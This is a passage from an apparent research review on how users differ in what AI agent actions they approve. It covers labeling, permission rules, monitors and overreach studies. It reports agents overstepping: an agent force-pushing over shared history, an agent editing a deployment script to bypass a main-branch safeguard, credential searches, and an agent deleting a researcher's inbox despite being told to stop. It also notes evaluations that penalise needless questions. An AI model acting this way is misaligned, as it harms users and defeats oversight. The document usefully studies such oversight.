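To test style itself, they fine-tuned a smaller model separately on each group, leaving out the hands-off users because they had no interventions to predict. For hands-on and collaborative users, the model trained on their own style had the best timing score. For takeover users, the hands-on model did better, probably because the takeover data contained only 11 interventions. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the three models were equally good and the comparisons independent, the matching model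 would still score best for at least two of the three groups about 26% of the time by chance. The comparison is also only between the style models, so it doesn't show how much any of them improves on the general model.

A follow-up study put the models into a working agent that asked for help only when it predicted that the user would intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher than participants had rated the original agent. Only four of the sixteen had used both agents, and the study did not compare a style-specific version with a general one. The result supports asking at better moments, but it does not show whether those moments need to differ between users.

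Working style also depends on the task, so someone who lets an agent book flights alone may want to be closely involved in a page layout. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) watched 12 professional designers share a canvas with an agent. In about a third of 255 turns, the designers worked at the same time as the agent, for example by finishing a pending part themselves or developing their own copy of a half-made design. None of the four web styles describes this simultaneous work well. The same designers also moved between delegating, directing and working alongside the agent.

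### Risk tolerance

Evidence about risk tolerance comes mostly from what people say they would allow. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. They disagreed much more about riskier requests: 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 56.1% would never grant administrator ("root") access, and 23.4% would never let it delete anything. A ban on administrator access would therefore match the wishes of the 56% who would never grant it but overrule some of the other 44%.

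The respondents also differed in how they handled prompts. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default, while 22% refused to give blanket permission and wanted to be asked each time. Prompts must therefore help some users catch a larger share of objectionable actions than others, and a prompt that protects a careful reader may do almost nothing for someone who approves by default.

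Some of this caution depends on circumstances. One interviewee became warier after reading "horror stories" about agents, while another stopped caring as the requests grew familiar. A third said they had three hours to deliver something and shipped the code without reading any of it. In the survey, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

The survey relied on volunteers' self-reports, and the researchers could not compare answers by seniority or by tool. They also did not measure risk attitude. Someone who would never grant administrator access may dislike risk, may know unusually well how much damage it can do, or may have an employer who forbids it. An agent that attributed all three refusals to temperament would make different mistakes depending on the person's actual reason, for example by continuing to refuse after the employer had changed the policy.

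An experiment can hold the situation constant. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 people used an agent that spoke for them in a group chat. Depending on the participant's group, the agent posted every message without asking, asked for approval each time, or asked only when it detected sensitive information. The researchers also varied how much of the participants' personal information the agent could use. People whose agent asked only about sensitive messages worried less about privacy and trusted the agent more than those who approved every message. They also felt more in control, though they had fewer decisions to make.

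Full autonomy made no significant difference to average privacy concern, trust or willingness to use the agent, compared with approving every message. Individuals may still have differed in their reactions, because the average would not move if full autonomy reassured half of the participants and alarmed the other half equally. Each person used only one version of the agent, so nobody can tell from the results how any one person would have reacted to another version. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for age, education, AI literacy and several other characteristics, but not for risk tolerance.

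No study appears to measure people's risk attitudes directly and then test whether those attitudes predict which agent actions they approve. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) comes closest. Its participants completed two investment tasks that measure willingness to take financial risks. An AI system then tried to predict their choices between lotteries, using either instructions they had written or choices they had already made. But choosing a lottery for oneself is different from approving a purchase, a deletion or an email by an agent, and someone who would happily buy a lottery ticket might still be furious about a purchase an agent made for them.

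How often users' risk tolerance matters also depends on what the agent does. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions that customers' agents took through its API, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Half of all the classified actions were in software engineering, where people can often undo a mistake, so the irreversible share would probably be higher for a payments assistant. A builder could reasonably start by measuring users' risk tolerance for irreversible actions.

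### Same goal, different instructions

Even users who want the same thing may get different behaviour from an agent. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), an experiment from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for AI agents that haggled over a used Toyota. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal left $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote instructions for both roles and earned a bonus based on how much their agents won, so everyone had the same goal and personal tastes should have made little difference.

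The outcomes still varied at least as much as when people bargained directly. The text of the instructions explained about 63% of the variation. Participants' measured characteristics, including demographics and personality, explained about 17%, although the agents had no access to them. The two figures may overlap, since these characteristics can affect what people write. The choice of AI model made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own goals "machine fluency".

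An agent's behaviour can therefore misrepresent what its user wants. Two travellers may both want the lounge pass, but only one may write instructions clear enough to get it. A system that learns from the purchases alone will wrongly record a difference in taste. Bargaining may exaggerate the effect, because a small change in tactics can shift the price or end the deal. Bronevetsky (2026), summarising a talk by Imas, notes that the variation might shrink as developers train agents specifically to negotiate, and grow if their users want different things.

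Identical instructions also produce a range of outcomes, because a language model's output varies from run to run. The researchers therefore had to show that differences between people exceeded this random variation. Measuring approval raises the same problem, because people do not always give the same answer twice.

### A procedure for measuring variation

Asking users the same question more than once helps distinguish those who disagree with each other from those who are undecided. A builder can use the repeated answers to measure how much of the variation comes from lasting differences between users.

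1. Choose about 30 actions from the agent's own records, roughly in proportion to how often each kind occurs. A set made up only of controversial actions would exaggerate disagreement.
2. Recruit about 40 people who actually use the agent and show everyone the same actions in the same circumstances, as Yan did with the simulated day. Ask whether they would approve of the agent taking the action without asking, how much an unwanted action would cost them, and how much they would pay to avoid the question.
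3. About two weeks later, show each person ten of the actions again without pointing out that they are repeats.
4. Calculate how often two different users disagree about the same action (D_between) and how often one user gives a different answer the second time (D_within).

The share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between users is then

S = 1 − D_within / D_between.

To see why, suppose each user has a fixed chance of approving an action, with mean m and variance V across users. Two users chosen at random disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). Two answers from the same user differ with probability 2m(1 − m) − 2V. Half the gap between these rates is V, and dividing V by the total variance of a yes-or-no answer, m(1 − m), gives S.

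Suppose ten users judge the lounge pass, and six approve while four refuse. Of the 45 pairs of users, 24 disagree, so D_between is 53%. If one user in ten gives a different answer the second time, D_within is 10% and S = 1 − 0.10/0.53 ≈ 0.81, so most of the disagreement reflects real differences between users. If five in ten do, S is about 0.06, and there are almost no real differences for personal predictions to capture. For the novices and experts deciding whether to install a package, D_between is 49.5% and D_within is 25%, so S is about one half.

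Ten users and one action are far too few in practice, so the builder should average both disagreement rates across the repeated actions before dividing. With 40 people and ten repeats each, an estimated D_within of 20% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points if all the answers were independent. The actual margin is somewhat larger because one person's answers are related. If the gap between sessions is too short, people may remember their first answers and seem more consistent than they are, while a gap that is too long gives them time to really change their minds.

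Some repeats should change the circumstances, for example by moving the file deletion from a personal laptop to a work one, or by adding a deadline. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes the data-sharing preferences that Wu and colleagues collected as varying widely between users and across contexts for the same user. If answers change much more often when the circumstances change than when they stay the same, the agent needs better information about the situation, which a more detailed user profile would do little to provide.

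The builder should also record each person's expertise at the task, experience with the agent, working style and, if possible, score on an investment task. These traits may explain less of V than the differences between group averages suggest. Suppose V is 0.1225, as in the package example, and novices approve 50% of the time on average and experts 60%. With equal numbers of each, the difference between the groups accounts for 0.05² = 0.0025 of V, or about 2%. Asking users whether they are novices would then barely improve the predictions, even though a large enough survey would find a clear difference between the groups.

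The costs that users state need the same correction, because people are inconsistent about money too. The builder can take half the average squared difference between users' first and second answers and subtract it from the variance across users. The result estimates how much the costs really differ. For a first count of who needs different treatment, the builder can use the average approval rate p for each action and count the users the agent should ask. These are the users whose cost c is above q/(1 − p), where q is the user's own cost of a question. Anyone close to the threshold should answer again before the builder counts them on either side.

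## Whose judgement the approval labels record

Few approval labels come from the person the agent was working for. More often, an employee of the developer, a paid annotator or another language model reviews a record of what the agent did and labels whether "the user" would have approved. What the label measures depends on how the labeler interprets "the user".

### Answering for somebody else

A labeler who reads that the travel assistant bought the $25 lounge pass without asking might recall a rule from the labeling instructions, such as "purchases need confirmation". They might instead guess how a typical traveller would react, or consider whether they themselves would have minded. The record contains only a yes or a no, so nobody can tell afterwards which of these the labeler did.

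When labelers follow a rule, their labels reflect the opinion of whoever wrote the instructions. The labelers will agree with one another, and a builder may mistake this for agreement among users. When labelers guess what a typical traveller would approve, their labels reflect their beliefs about other people, which other labelers may share even if those beliefs are wrong. When labelers go by personal taste, their labels depend on their own circumstances, including how wealthy they are and how much experience they have with the task.

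If a share r of labelers apply a rule, a share t picture a typical user and the rest consult their own taste, the approval rate in the labels will be

r·R + t·T + (1 − r − t)·A.

Here R is 1 if the rule allows the action and 0 if it forbids it, T is the share of imagined users who approve, and A is the labelers' own approval rate. The real users' approval rate does not appear. Suppose half of the labelers apply a rule against unrequested purchases. Another 30% picture a typical traveller, and four in five of them expect approval. The remaining 20% go by their own preferences, and half of them would approve. The approval rate in the labels is then 0 + 0.24 + 0.10 = 34%. If the developer changed the rule to allow purchases under $50, the rate would rise to 84%, even though travellers' preferences stayed the same.

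### Developers' own staff

In March 2026, Anthropic reported testing its auto-mode classifier on two sets of data from its own employees. One contained 10,000 tool calls from their ordinary work with Claude Code, and the other contained 52 overeager actions, which an employee had denied or somebody had flagged afterwards.

The employees were the agent's actual users in these sessions, so a denial is good evidence of what the employee wanted. A later flag is weaker evidence, because it may reflect a security standard that the employee would have ignored. The set also leaves out any action that an employee approved out of habit and nobody noticed. If Anthropic's engineers are all comfortable with an action, it will never enter the set, however many customers would object to it.

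The classifier missed 17% of the 52 actions, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent force-pushed, overwriting the history of the shared copy. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to correct these errors, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

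These errors are hard to fix partly because the right answer depends on who is asking. A developer who tidies the commit history before every merge may mean that by "clean up the PR". A newcomer who uses the same words may not know that a force-push can erase a colleague's work. A labeler who sees only the session has to decide what the request authorizes for users in general.

Anthropic makes that decision in a fixed template used for every user. Under this template, the classifier judges a command by what it would do, however innocent it looks. It treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not permit deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction. The classifier checks each action against a list of block rules, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for.

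Users can change three slots in the middle of the template:

- **Environment** lists the places the user trusts, such as a company's code repositories and cloud storage. By default, it contains only the repository the user is working in.
- **Block rules** list what the classifier should stop. There are more than twenty by default, covering actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs and deploying to production.
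- **Allow exceptions** list harmless actions that would otherwise match a block rule, such as installing packages the project already declares.

A user can therefore tell the classifier that a storage bucket is safe, but the slots do not change how it interprets that user's words. Someone who usually phrases orders as questions will run into more blocks than someone who states them directly, even if both want the same thing.

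Anthropic's reasons for blocking particular actions also show which user it imagines. A user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the local ones, so the agent should not delete the remote ones. A user may consider a script confidential, so the agent should not post it to a public sharing site. These reasons concern what some users might object to rather than what most would. If 30% of users meant only their local branches, a labeler picturing the typical user would allow the remote branches to be deleted, while one following Anthropic's reasoning would block it.

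The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in the employees' ordinary work, but this figure is also an average. Every employee might have one harmless action in 250 blocked, or one employee in fifty might have a fifth of theirs blocked while the others have none. A builder could tell which by recording whose work each action came from.

### OpenAI's "reasonable user"

OpenAI uses an imagined user when it grades how badly an agent has misbehaved. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in July, describes a severity scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers misaligned behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without asking or uploading potentially sensitive files to an unapproved service. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

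OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats the definition word for word. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* followed in November 2026, so its wording is the better starting point for a builder who wants to borrow the scale.

An automated monitor applies the definition, relying largely on the agent's written reasoning. For the September card, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation, had a new model produce a replacement, and used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. The monitor gave GPT-6 Astra 34 flags at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

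The employees never saw these simulated actions, so the monitor had to predict their reactions. The comparison between the two models is still informative, because the same monitor evaluated both on the same tasks. The absolute rates, 0.063% and 0.135%, depend much more on the monitor's threshold for flagging an action. Even the comparison may not hold for every user. Astra received fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials, which could matter a lot to someone whose machine holds the keys to a payment system.

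It is also debatable who would object in the flagged cases. In one, a user asked for emergency changes to be deployed straight from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and then tried to deploy. Some engineers in the middle of an outage would welcome that, but their employer, which put the safeguard there, might not. The phrase "a reasonable user" doesn't specify whose objection counts when the user and the employer disagree.

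The definition combines two judgements that can vary separately. An expert may anticipate that a coding agent will look for stored credentials and still object strongly. A novice may be surprised by the search but not object, because they don't see the danger. If 60% of users would not anticipate an action and 60% would strongly object to it, the share who meet both conditions could be anything from 20% to 60%. A builder who wants to check the monitor against real users must ask the same people both questions.

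OpenAI also labels questions as needless without asking the user. One evaluation in the July card counts a request for confirmation as unnecessary, and as a way of avoiding the task, if the agent could already proceed and no policy or ambiguity required it to ask. The business traveller would agree, but the ask-first traveller wants the questions that this evaluation penalises.

Still, written rules have the advantage that a model can follow them. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces, with and without a policy on when to obtain the user's approval. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Labels based on such a policy are consistent and easy to audit, but they are not a survey of what users want.

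### Paid annotators

Paid annotators usually have no connection to the person whose reaction they are predicting. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, tested how well such annotators predict a user's rating. They recruited 39 crowd workers from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom to chat with a language model, either about an emotional experience of their own or about an encyclopedia topic. After each conversation, the worker rated it from 1 to 5. For 96 of the 314 conversations, three other people read the transcript and rated it as if they were the user.

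The researchers compared the two sets of ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the conversations in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On ratings of how much the user liked the conversation, the correlation was 0.35 for encyclopedia topics and 0.14 for emotional experiences. These figures are imprecise because there were only about 50 conversations of each kind, and the second could plausibly be anywhere between −0.14 and 0.40.

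Comparing the averages would not have revealed the problem, because in the emotional conversations the users' mean rating was 3.47 and the outsiders' was 3.50. The outsiders were right about how much people liked these conversations in general, but had little idea which ones a particular person had liked.

The outsiders also disagreed with one another, which accounts for some of the mismatch. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was below 0.25 on every question. At 0.25, the average of three ratings would have a reliability of about 0.5, so its expected correlation with even a perfect measure of what users felt would be at most √0.5 ≈ 0.7. Correcting for this raises the correlation of 0.35 to about 0.5 and the correlation of 0.14 to about 0.2. More annotators would reduce this noise, but they would still be reading about someone else's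 experience.

In one conversation, a user describing a tax return began rather formally, while the system was chatty. The user gradually became more casual. The user rated the similarity of the two styles at 2, but the outsiders' average rating was 4.33. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user noticed the early mismatch and the effort of adapting, while the outsiders noticed that the styles had converged by the end. Similarly, a labeler reading an agent's log might see that it completed a booking but miss that the user spent ten anxious minutes wondering what it was doing.

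In the encyclopedia conversations, the outsiders could see whether the system had been consistent, and their ratings of this correlated at 0.47 with how much the user liked the conversation. Their direct guesses about liking correlated at 0.35, though the sample is too small to be sure of the difference. A builder could try the same approach with agents by asking labelers whether anyone requested the action, whether the user can undo it and who else it affects, and then learning from real users how much each of these matters to them.

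All of this concerns open-ended chat, where what people like is largely personal. Outsiders are probably better at recognising that nobody wants an agent to wipe a production database. They have less information in cases like the lounge pass, where approval depends on a bank balance they can't see.

### Model graders

Developers often replace paid annotators with a language model, which is cheaper and doesn't make mistakes from fatigue. They usually validate the model by showing that it agrees with human annotators. That test can mislead if the annotators don't agree with users.

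Numaya and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how similar the system's style was to the user's. In the encyclopedia conversations, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the outsiders' ratings of the conversation, but only at 0.27 with the users' own. Most other comparisons also showed a stronger correlation with the outsiders' ratings. One exception was the rating of style itself in the emotional conversations, where the correlation with the users' ratings was slightly higher, although both correlations were below 0.2.

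Even a high score against annotators would not show how well a model predicts users' ratings. If the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with the annotators' ratings, and the annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the users', the correlation between the model's ratings and the users' could be anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.72. Only comparing the model's ratings with the users' own can narrow that range.

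Language models also have preferences of their own, which can differ from those of real readers. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They used votes to sort the answers to each question into four levels of popularity, then asked language models to write an answer for each level. When asked for more popular answers, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. The collected answers with more votes tended to have more emotional appeal and striking expression, and slightly less explicit reasoning.

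The researchers then used the models' own answers to learn a rule for predicting popularity, and applied the rule to real answers. Its predictions correlated with the real popularity levels at between −0.10 and −0.04, depending on the model, so the rule was useless. When the researchers showed the models a real answer from the target level, the correlation rose to between 0.07 and 0.16.

This result raises a concern for anyone using a model to label an agent's behaviour, although votes on a website are not approvals of an agent's actions, and writing a popular answer is a different task from grading one. If the grader favours explicit reasoning, it may approve an action because the agent explained it well, even if the user would have cared only about the lost money. Consistent with this, Anthropic's classifier did worse on the overeager actions when it could also read the agent's messages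 and the tools' output. Anthropic suspects that the longer record was harder to read and that the agent's framing influenced the classifier's decision.

### What aggregation deletes

Whoever the labelers are, developers usually combine their answers into one label by majority vote. To measure how much disagreement this removes, a researcher needs many people's answers to the same questions.

In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) asked twenty people, ranging from students with one design course to working designers, to compare the same 600 pairs of phone screens. For each pair, they said which screen was better and whether it was much better. Two participants chosen at random agreed on the better screen 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

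Choices of "better" matched the majority 66.9% of the time, and choices of "much better" 77.7%. Majority labels would therefore differ from about 30% of the 12,000 judgements, including about 650 in which the person strongly preferred the other screen.

Strength of feeling was hard to compare across participants. One chose "much better" for only one pair out of 600, while another chose it for 562. If human labelers apply a standard that uses the word "strongly", such as OpenAI's, some will likewise use it for almost everything and others for almost nothing.

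Indecision explains only part of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues later showed 13 of the participants the 106 pairs that had divided the group 10–10 or 11–9 and let them change their choices, but they kept 92.7% of them. The measure of lasting differences introduced for lounge passes and package installations gives S = 1 − 0.073/0.525 ≈ 0.86. The true value is probably lower, since participants could see their earlier choices. Their written explanations often mentioned the same features, such as a dark background, which one person gave as a reason for choosing a screen and another as a reason for rejecting it.

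Agreement also varied by type of screen, from 72% for forms down to 54–57% for login pages and media players. It probably varies by type of agent action too, so a single label may be adequate for some actions and nearly meaningless for others.

Some builders go further than a majority vote and keep only the cases on which every labeler agrees. This mostly removes the cases on which users differ, although it looks like a way to get cleaner data. In a set of 1,000 actions, for example, 800 might each be acceptable to 95% of people and the other 200 to only half. A few people chosen at random label each action, and the builder uses those labels to test an agent that always goes ahead.

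| Labels used in the test | Actions left | Share of divisive actions | Agent's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's own answer | 1,000 | 20% | 86% |
| Majority of three | 1,000 | 20% | 89% |
| Unanimous among three | 736 | 7% | 97% |
| Unanimous among five | 632 | 2% | 99% |

The agent is the same in every row, and users disagree with it about one time in seven. Adding labelers makes the test look more rigorous, but it also removes more of the cases that would reveal the agent's mistakes.

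A builder might also use unanimity to decide when the agent should ask, letting it act without asking only if every labeler approves. Actions that labelers disagree about then stay in the data, labeled as ones to ask about. This protects the budget traveller but means more needless questions for the business traveller, and the number of needless questions rises with each additional labeler.

### Better labels and what they cost

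The most direct remedy is to ask the actual user. An agent can ask after the task, when a question no longer interrupts the work, but a user who knows that a risky deletion turned out fine may be too forgiving. Serious overreach is also rare, which is a greater difficulty. At the rate the monitor flagged Astra, a builder would need about 160,000 tasks to collect 100 actions at severity 3 or above. Anthropic's set of 52 is small for the same reason: the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to notice. A builder can collect more answers by showing users an action the agent might have taken in their own recent work, but those answers will be about a hypothetical loss.

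A cheaper option is to describe the user to the labelers. "Would someone with twenty dollars to spare approve of this purchase?" is a better question than "Would the user approve?" because it at least gets labelers to think of the same person. They are still outsiders guessing, but seeing real decisions by similar people may improve their guesses, much as a real example helped the models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of online answers. Each description also needs its own labels. If three labelers judge 1,000 actions for each of three travellers, they make 9,000 judgements. Peng and colleagues paid $15.55 an hour for comparisons that took 15 to 24 seconds, so at that rate the labels would cost between about $580 and $930. Reading an agent's log takes much longer than looking at two screens, so the real cost could easily be ten times as high. Simulated users are cheaper still, but they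 need separate testing.

Builders who already collect several votes on each action can keep them all, along with an anonymous identifier for each labeler. Storage costs almost nothing, but a long record of one person's choices can reveal a lot about them and needs protecting. The predictor can then learn either the share of labelers who approved or each labeler's pattern. But three votes give only a rough estimate of the share who approve. If users are evenly divided, the standard error is 29 percentage points with three votes and 11 with twenty. A budget of 12,000 judgements could cover 12,000 actions once, 4,000 actions three times, or 600 actions twenty times, as Peng and colleagues did. A sensible compromise is to collect two or three votes on every action and pay for more only on the kinds of action where those votes conflict.

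When the follow-up study also asked for reasons, participants spent two to three minutes on each pair, about seven times as long as on a plain choice. Asking is probably worth the extra time only for divisive actions, where the reasons can show whether people disagree about the action or have read the situation differently.

Finally, a builder can ask labelers both whether they would allow the action for themselves and whether the user would. This roughly doubles the work, and the first answer may influence the second, so the order of the questions should vary. Comparing the answers shows how much labelers rely on their own taste. Suppose 80% of the labelers who would allow an action themselves predict that the user would too, compared with 30% of those who would not allow it. If 70% of the labelers would allow it, the approval rate in the labels is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%.

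If a survey finds that only 40% of real users would allow the action, the builder can reweight the labelers to match. That brings the figure down to 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%, which is still ten points too high. Reweighting by taste can't remove the remaining error, because it comes from labelers guessing wrongly about other people.

That survey can be fairly small. With answers from 200 real users, a builder can estimate the approval rate for one action to within about 7 percentage points. If 100 of them are novices and 100 are experts, the estimate for each group is within about 10 points. A builder who runs the survey on a few dozen actions can find out which kinds of action have accurate cheap labels, and spend the rest of the budget on the others.

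## Letting users state how much initiative they want

A builder can let users say in advance what they would approve, instead of relying on outsiders' guesses. Users can choose an overall autonomy level, set rules for types of consequence such as spending or deleting, or write instructions in plain language. Some products combine these forms. In Claude Code, a mode sets the baseline and the user adds rules that allow or block particular tools, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. A deny rule blocks an action in every mode, even the one that skips permission prompts.

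In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let permissions differ between users. Six accept plain language, which is easy to write but leaves a lot to interpretation. Some offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never", which are clear but coarse. One accepts program code, which can express almost anything but few people can write. Five predict permissions from the context, without the user stating anything. None of the 21 combined little effort for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

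### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five autonomy levels by the user's role. They treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, since a very capable agent can still consult its user before every step. The table applies their roles to the airport trip.

| Role | What it asks of the user | On the airport trip |
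|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plan the work and call on the agent for each piece | The user compares rides and tells the assistant which to book |
| Collaborator | Share the planning and the work, and take over when necessary | The user picks the ride while the assistant updates the calendar |
| Consultant | Supply preferences, expertise and feedback when the agent asks | The assistant asks how much comfort is worth, then plans the trip |
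| Approver | Say what needs approval, sign off those actions and supply passwords | The assistant picks out the lounge pass and asks for a yes or no |
| Observer | Read the activity log and press the emergency stop if necessary | The user finds the pass in the log |

An agent asks consultants and approvers different kinds of questions. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, an agent preparing a research report might ask a consultant what the report needs to do, whereas it would choose a format itself and ask an approver to confirm it. The consultant has to think harder, but the agent learns more from the answer. Approvers may also stop paying attention and approve everything. Observers can't correct the agent except by shutting it down, and Feng and colleagues think the risks of that arrangement may outweigh its benefits in most cases.

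An overall level is quick to choose, but it records only how involved the user wants to be. The budget traveller and the ask-first traveller would both choose to be approvers. The assistant would then offer both a lounge pass on every trip, and the budget traveller, who would always refuse it, needs a rule against extras. A user may also want to switch roles, as the designers in Son and colleagues' study did.

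### What happened when people wrote their own rules

Yan tested rules by type of consequence in August 2026, using the simulated day of eighteen actions, seven of them overreach. The 113 participants supervised the assistant in one of three ways:

- **Approving everything.** These 34 people allowed or denied all eighteen actions.
- **Automatic review.** A language model had allowed eight actions in advance. These 44 people decided on the other ten, which included all seven overreach actions.
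- **Writing rules.** Before the day began, these 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, at 40%, compared with 54% under automatic review and 60% among people who approved everything. After adjusting for the action and the order of events, Yan estimated the gap between writing rules and approving everything at 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted gap between writing rules and automatic review was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

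Most of the rules didn't decide anything in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories and so still received thirteen permission prompts. Under the "ask" rules, participants were prompted about 199 overreach actions and approved 133 by hand. These made up most of the 148 overreach actions that ran, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

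| Overreach action | Approved everything | Automatic review | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
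| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| All prompts about overreach | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

The last column leaves out anyone whose rule was "allow" or "never", but that can't explain the whole difference. Four of the 35 people who wrote rules received no prompt about the lounge pass. Even if all four had been asked and refused, the approval rate would have been 19 of 35, or 54%, well above the 32% among people who were asked to approve everything.

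Fatigue is an unlikely explanation too, because the people who received the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreach. People who wrote rules received about eleven prompts and people with automatic review about ten, yet their approval rates differed by 21 percentage points. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the dangers, but Yan did not ask for their reasons.

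Yan describes the result as a gap between having a preference and committing to a rule. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle two examples from each category, and their answers suggest that many had good reason not to commit. Of the 114 "ask" rules, 51 came from people who had answered "ask" both times, so the rule matched their preference. Another 53 came from people who had answered the two examples differently, so no single rule would have matched both answers. Only 10 came from people who had answered "allow" both times or "never" both times.

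The sixteen "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, but they also blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required. A ban on spending, for example, blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so a ban there would have blocked nothing useful. But people had to choose their rules without knowing what the assistant would try to do, and for that category 23 chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow".

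Since users welcome some overreach, a better measure for approval prediction is how often outcomes matched what people had earlier said they wanted. Outcomes matched about 75% of the time for people who approved everything and 74% under automatic review. Writing rules did not reliably improve on automatic review, and its estimated match rate was 3.3 points lower. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so a builder can't rely on a satisfaction survey to find out which design serves users better.

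Rules reduced interruptions from 18 prompts to about 11, but the total time hardly changed. People who wrote rules spent 129 seconds, and people who approved everything spent 142. The rule-writers spent about 98 seconds answering prompts, so writing the rules took about 31. If later days were similar, keeping the same rules would save about 44 seconds a day.

The study has serious limits. It was an eleven-minute simulation with no real money, messages or files at stake, and Yan was its only author. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing rules. Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then recruited 19 more for the rule-writing group alone, bringing it to 35. Among the people assigned at random, the gap between writing rules and approving everything was 25.0 points, with a confidence interval from 9.8 to 40.2. The later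 recruits therefore didn't create the effect, but this check includes only 16 rule writers.

### Whether agents comply with rules and instructions

A ban on spending works only if the system can identify which tools spend money. Yan built a separate program that uses a language model to sort tools into categories of consequence from their names, descriptions and input formats. It matched human annotators on the main type of action for 90% of 100 tools the model had not seen. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The remaining misses were tools that the model had misclassified with confidence. The experiment with the 113 participants used fixed categories, so these errors did not affect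 its results.

Users can give instructions in plain language without categories, but the agent may ignore them. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and continued when told to stop.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a written statement of scope helps. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 76 requests, identical except that one stated what the user consented to, and ran Claude Code on both with three different models.

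| Model | Overreach without the statement | Overreach with it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 21.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.8% | 3.9% |

These scenarios were especially sensitive to the statement. In a broader set of 500, which also varied the wording, the files and the temptations to overreach, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. The software around the model made a much larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of tasks in Claude Code with the permission checks off, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

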